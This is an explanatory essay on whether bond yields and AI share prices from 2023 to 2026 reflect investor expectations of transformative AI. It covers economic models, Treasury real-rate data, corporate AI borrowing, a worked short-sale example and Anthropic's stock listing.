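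Another possibility is that the people who gain from AI are not the people who set bond prices. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of this kind. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages may expect to become poorer even while the economy booms, so they save more and buy safe bonds.

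Chow and colleagues considered unequal gains in 2023 and thought they would weaken the rise in rates without removing it. They argued that the newly rich would have little reason to save and that their wealth would give them the most influence over rates. They also thought that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit almost everyone. Maresca's result instead requires that the losers be numerous enough to matter and that their demand determine the price of bonds.

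The economist Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result without assuming that anyone gets poorer. In Caballero's model, which Andrews and Farboodi also discuss, an AI boom makes rich households richer, and rich households save a larger share of what they have. The extra saving lowers interest rates, which helps keep share prices and AI investment high. Yields could therefore fall even as expectations rise for almost everyone.

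The link between growth and rates could also fail for the reason Trammell gave, that growth may come as new or better goods. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Decker 2025) gives the example of television, which has become both cheaper and much better. If people expected AI to lead to a $50,000 treatment that added ten healthy years of life, they would save more now to buy it when it became available, and rates could fall. Rates would fall for this reason only if the new goods were valuable enough to outweigh the abundance of everything else.

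As a fourth explanation, Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes US government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending does not. They cite the Congressional Budget Office, the official budget forecaster, which estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. At that rate, a 0.1-point fall in yields would require investors to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.015 points.

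Andrews and Farboodi found little evidence in other markets that yields fell because government debt had become safer. The price of insurance against a US government default hardly changed around AI model releases, even though five-year yields fell. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between company and government bond yields should have widened after good news about AI. Instead, it widened around releases that moved the forecast later. These tests are not decisive, because AI news can also change the risk of lending to companies, and default insurance does not cover losses from inflation. But lower expected inflation cannot explain why yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

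*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the asset manager PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. The lower premium could fit with safer debt or greater demand for safe assets. By this estimate, only about half of the fall reflects lower expectations of future short-term rates.

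None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise around releases where the Metaculus forecast moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases were not really bad news. They found that the forecast probability on another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 apparently disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Almost all of this evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because by autumn 2023 the probability was above 95% and could hardly rise further.

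### When competition for AI raises rates

A year before publishing the model in which AI lowers interest rates, Maresca published one in which AI raises them far more than Chow and colleagues predicted. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI replaces all human labour on arrival, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

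People therefore save to get ahead of one another, but since everyone does the same, nobody gains a larger share. Only capital counts towards the share, so anyone who lends money instead gives up a chance to own more of the future AI workforce, and will do so only for a high interest rate. Using Cotra's forecast, Maresca gets a one-year rate of 9.9%, compared with 3.1% without this competition, and a 30-year rate of 12.2%, compared with 7.2%. Using a Metaculus forecast that gives early arrival a higher probability, the one-year rate is 16.3%.

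Households in the model initially save about 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme, and they all start with the same wealth and beliefs. The result depends even more on the assumption that bonds don't count towards a household's share in the same way as capital. If they did, lenders would give up nothing, and the interest rate would follow the ordinary return on capital, which falls in the model as people save more. The same increase in saving could therefore raise or lower rates, depending on which assets people think will give them a claim on AI.

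### What this means for Shulman's claim

Together, these models imply that investors could react strongly to AI without much visible effect on the level of interest rates. Borrowing for data centres could push rates up while rich or worried savers push them down. Horwich (2026) writes in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that a similar offset is already happening within borrowing, as lower investment in housing counteracts the effect of data centres for now.

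Shulman's view that most investors do not take an intelligence explosion seriously came from talking to them, so it does not depend on bond yields. Changes in yields around AI model releases hardly contradict it. Andrews and Farboodi count AI as transformative if it has a large and sustained effect on living standards, which could happen with growth far below 30% a year. A bond trader could respond to a new model because they expect slightly lower inflation, without having any view on whether AI will soon automate AI research.

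Shulman's prediction that rates will rise is more open to doubt. Even if he is right about AI and investors come to agree with him, extra demand for safe assets could outweigh the competition for capital and keep rates where they are. In that case, the low rates that Patel asked about would not be evidence against his view of AI.

The explanations that rely on small effects are weaker replies to the original argument. For example, safer government debt can lower yields only until the risk of default is gone, and even Kung, Lustig and Paron assume that real rates rise with productivity in the long run. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that he still thought growth above 10% would "certainly push up interest rates a lot". Maresca's 2026 model has growth of 11% and a rate near zero, so the two disagree about the kind of world Shulman expects. Yield movements of a tenth of a point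 around model releases cannot settle that disagreement. A better test may be the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds. It rises from 6% to more than 20% in Maresca's model, although economists can only estimate it.

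## Interest rates and AI shares from June 2023 to December 2026

Shulman expected AI shares to rise first and real interest rates to follow. By December 2026 both had risen, in roughly that order. An ordinary investment boom would also raise both, so it is unclear whether either rise has much to do with an intelligence explosion.

### How far rates rose

The 30-year real rate averaged 1.64% in June 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures published in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). That was almost the same as the 1.6% that Chow and colleagues used for the end of 2022. The table shows later figures, which are monthly averages where no day is given.

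| Date | US 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| June 2023 | 1.64% |
| October 2023 | 2.48% |
| October 2025 | 2.41% |
| 31 March 2026 | 2.75% |
| 20 August 2026 | 2.97% |
| 24 September 2026 | about 2.95% |

The March figure is the one Halperin read out to the Mercatus Center. The August figure comes from a government auction reported in Enna (2026), *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, and the September figure comes from Kotok (2026), *The Scott Bessent Trade*. The August yield was the highest at an auction of 30-year inflation-linked bonds since October 2001, when buyers got 3.465%.

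Ten-year real rates rose later and faster. They averaged 2.04% in May 2026 and 2.64% in September, according to another Federal Reserve series, ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). On 2 December the rate was 2.91%, 1.06 percentage points higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Lange (2026) reported in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* that it reached 2.95% the next day.

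Almost all of the increase in long-term yields from June 2023 to August 2026 was in the real rate, which is the part the interest-rate argument is about, rather than in expected inflation. The ordinary 30-year yield was 3.85% on 30 June 2023 (Nash 2023, *Treasury Yields Snapshot*). Subtracting the real rate leaves about 2.2%, which is roughly the inflation that investors expected. Enna estimated the same gap at 2.26% at the August 2026 auction, so it had hardly changed in three years, even though consumer prices rose 4.1% in the year to October 2026. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the rise in ten-year yields after February 2026 was also almost entirely in the real rate.

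The timing fits an AI explanation less well. The two-point rise of 2022 had already happened when ChatGPT came out. The 30-year real rate rose another 0.84 points between June and October 2023 but was slightly lower two years later, although AI had improved greatly in that time. Only the last half point or so of the rise, from late 2025, coincided with heavy borrowing by AI companies.

### Borrowing by AI companies or by governments

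That borrowing is the leading explanation for the rise in 2026. In an August analysis for Reuters, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had already sold almost $220 billion of bonds that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Vivek Paul of the BlackRock Investment Institute described "a competition for capital" with few recent precedents. In *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, Ma (2026) explained that when investors put money into company bonds instead of government bonds, the government has to offer a higher yield to find enough buyers.

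Shulman had described much the same mechanism in 2023. By August 2026, many investors and analysts agreed that AI borrowing was playing a growing role in pushing up Treasury yields, according to National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026). The ordinary 30-year yield passed 5.61% in late September, its highest since 2002. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) cited both the supply of company debt and fears of inflation as causes.

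The economist Robin Brooks blames the government's budget deficit instead, and argued in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026) that data on American saving and investment overwhelmingly support this view. He later added that companies as a whole were not overspending their income by nearly as much as they did in the technology bubble of the early 2000s, whereas the government's overspending was large by historical standards. Robertson put the US deficit for 2026 at $1.9 trillion, or about 6% of GDP, several times what the AI companies were borrowing.

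But a large deficit that stays the same cannot easily explain a rise in real rates. The US deficit was already around 6% of GDP in 2023, when the 30-year real rate was 1.64%. Borrowing by the big technology companies, by contrast, had more than doubled in a year. Brooks's explanation works only if investors have become more worried about the growing debt and so demand a higher premium for holding it.

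AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, after the US midterm elections, because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) reasoned that if AI had been raising long-term yields, they should have fallen along with the shares. He looked at the two-year yield, the ten-year yield and the "10y10y forward", the yield that current prices imply for a ten-year bond bought ten years from now. For example, if ten-year bonds yield 5% and 20-year bonds yield 5.4%, the second decade has to yield about 5.8% to make up the average. The two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the forward yield did not.

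The test is more informative about the distant future than about 2026. A data-centre boom that lasts a few years should mostly affect yields over those years. The ten-year yield did fall, even though a strong jobs report the same week, with 165,000 new jobs against the 70,000 that forecasters expected, would normally push yields up. But the fall did not last, and the ten-year real rate rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% ten days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

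By contrast, the ordinary 30-year yield had fallen by 0.1 points to 5.43% three weeks earlier, on 15 October, despite two worse-than-expected inflation reports. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, linked the fall to doubts about whether AI investment would pay off. Bonds of the data-centre company CoreWeave had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar, and the research firm Gartner had estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 but get only $3.6 trillion. Yardeni took the fall in yields as support for his view that they had risen earlier because the economy was growing faster than expected. One day in October and one week in November are too little evidence to choose between his view and Brooks's.

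Both accounts may understate the role of central banks. Over the year to early December 2026, the two-year yield rose by 1.34 percentage points and the ten-year yield by 0.96. The 30-year yield rose by only 0.62 points in the year to 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Worry about government debt decades from now should raise the longest yields most. The two-year yield rose most instead, which looks more like investors preparing for the Federal Reserve to raise rates. In early December, traders considered an increase that month practically certain. Enna traces much of the 2026 rise in yields to inflation caused by the war in Iran, which would also explain why traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

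Real yields in Britain and Germany were also around their highest in more than a decade in August 2026. One fund manager told Robertson that defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than AI. Most likely, several causes added up, and AI borrowing contributed part of the most recent half-point rise in the US.

### What a 3% real rate says about growth

Halperin did not think the higher rates had changed the argument. In March 2026 he told the Mercatus Center that the 30-year real rate, at 2.75%, was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms, and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy. He could imagine AI producing a boom like that of the late 1990s, and thought a much greater acceleration was possible in the long run. But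 he said markets were not expecting such an acceleration in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next 20. By September the 30-year real rate had risen only about another 0.2 percentage points.

A rough calculation supports him. The line that Chow and colleagues fitted in their 2023 post links a ten-year real rate of −0.2% to later growth of 0.7% a year, and a rate of 1.6% to growth of 2.6%. Each extra percentage point on the real rate goes with about 1.06 points of growth (1.9 ÷ 1.8). The December 2026 rate of 2.91% is 1.31 points above 1.6%, so the line gives growth of 2.6 + 1.31 × 1.06, or about 4% a year. Growth of 30% would require a real rate of more than 27%. Chow and colleagues warned against relying on the line, and 4% is not the market's forecast, but no reasonable change to the slope would make a rate of 2.91% imply explosive growth.

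Their model of transformative AI allows a less dismissive reading. In it, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises the 30-year rate by 1.1 points. The actual rate rose by about 1.3 points between June 2023 and September 2026. If AI were the only cause, investors' estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2043 would have risen from zero to slightly more than 20%. Deficits, inflation and the Federal Reserve also pushed rates up, so the true change in their estimate must be smaller, unless something else was holding rates down.

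The level of the rate suggests an even smaller effect from AI. The model predicts a real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, and the actual rate was about 2.95%, which leaves only about 0.15 points for AI to explain. In 2022 the model's prediction was 1.2 points too high, but by 2026 that gap had closed with no change to the model. The rate alone cannot show whether investors had begun to take AI seriously or rates had returned to normal after an unusually low period.

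### How the bet on rising rates did

The 2023 post suggested short-selling long-dated inflation-linked bonds. That trade made money, but less than the fall in bond prices, because a short seller has to pay the bond's lender everything the bond would have paid, including the adjustment for inflation.

For example, the government first sold the bond that Enna describes at a real yield of 2.473% in February 2026, with interest payments of 2.375% a year. At that yield, a short seller would have received about $9,793 for bonds with a face value of $10,000. By the August auction, the yield had risen to 2.973% and the price before adjusting for inflation had fallen to $8,832.

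| Short sale of $10,000 of the bond, February to August 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Gain from the fall in price | $961 |
| Inflation adjustment owed | −$270 |
| Interest payment owed in August | about −$122 |
| Gain before interest on the cash and borrowing fees | about $570 |

So a price fall of 9.8% became a profit of 5.8% in six months, with inflation and interest taking about two-fifths of the gain.

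Someone who bet against long-term inflation-linked bonds at the time of Shulman's interview would have made more than half of their gain from ordinary interest on cash. Suppose they sold short a 30-year bond paying 1.64% for $100 in June 2023. With the yield at about 2.95% in September 2026, the bond's price would have fallen to about $76 before inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 10% over that period, so buying the bond back would cost around $83.50, and the short seller would also owe between $5 and $6 in interest. That would leave a profit of about $11. If the cash from the original sale earned 4% a year, it would add about $14, for a total of about $25.

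The starting date also mattered a great deal. For someone who made the bet in October 2023, the 30-year real rate fell by half a percentage point within two months, which would have raised the price of such a bond by about 11%. Two years after the bet, the rate was still below where it started. A short seller using borrowed money might have had to close the position before 2026.

### How AI shares did

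Shulman's preference for shares over bonds turned out well. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index weighted towards technology companies, rose about 80%, from about 13,800 at the end of June 2023 to 24,773 on 3 December 2026. Investors could have made this gain without any skill in picking companies. Of the companies he named, Nvidia gained the most. It was worth about $1 trillion in June 2023, and in October 2025 it became the first company to reach $5 trillion. The 30-year real rate was lower that month than two years earlier, so AI shares rose well before the latest increase in rates, as he had predicted.

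Nvidia's profits grew even faster than its share price. It reported a profit of under $5 billion in the year to April 2023 and about $99 billion in the year to October 2025. Investors went from paying more than 200 times the past year's profit to paying about 50 times. In 2023 they were already betting that profits would soar, and they were right. These prices can be explained by investors expecting companies to keep buying a great many chips, even if they don't expect AI to take over AI research.

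Very different beliefs can also produce the same share price. One investor might be sure that a company's profits will quadruple. Another might see a 10% chance that an intelligence explosion will multiply them by 31, and expect no growth otherwise. Both expect four times today's profit on average (0.1 × 31 + 0.9 × 1 = 4), so if neither minds risk, both will pay the same for the share. Robertson's account of the market in August 2026 fits the first investor's belief better, since share prices were at record highs while companies were reporting very strong earnings.

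Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave the public its first chance to price a leading AI laboratory directly when it listed on the stock market. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day. That implies about 18 billion shares in total, so the public bought only around 5% of the company. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but on 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to *Fortune*. At that price, Anthropic would be worth about $2.2 trillion. Expectations about the long-term future of AI are unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks.

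The listing also bears out an objection that Chow and colleagues raised in 2023, that the public might not be able to buy shares in the winning companies. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, and all the growth up to that point had gone to its founders, employees and private investors. Someone who followed Shulman's approach through the stock market could have gained from that growth only indirectly, by owning shares in Anthropic's suppliers or in the listed companies that owned part of it.

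AI companies still made up a far smaller share of the world's assets than Shulman thought they should if investors believed in explosive growth. Of the $500 trillion in world assets given in the forum post, Anthropic's $2.2 trillion is about 0.4% and Nvidia's $5 trillion is 1%. Adding 20 more companies the size of Nvidia would bring the total to just over a fifth.
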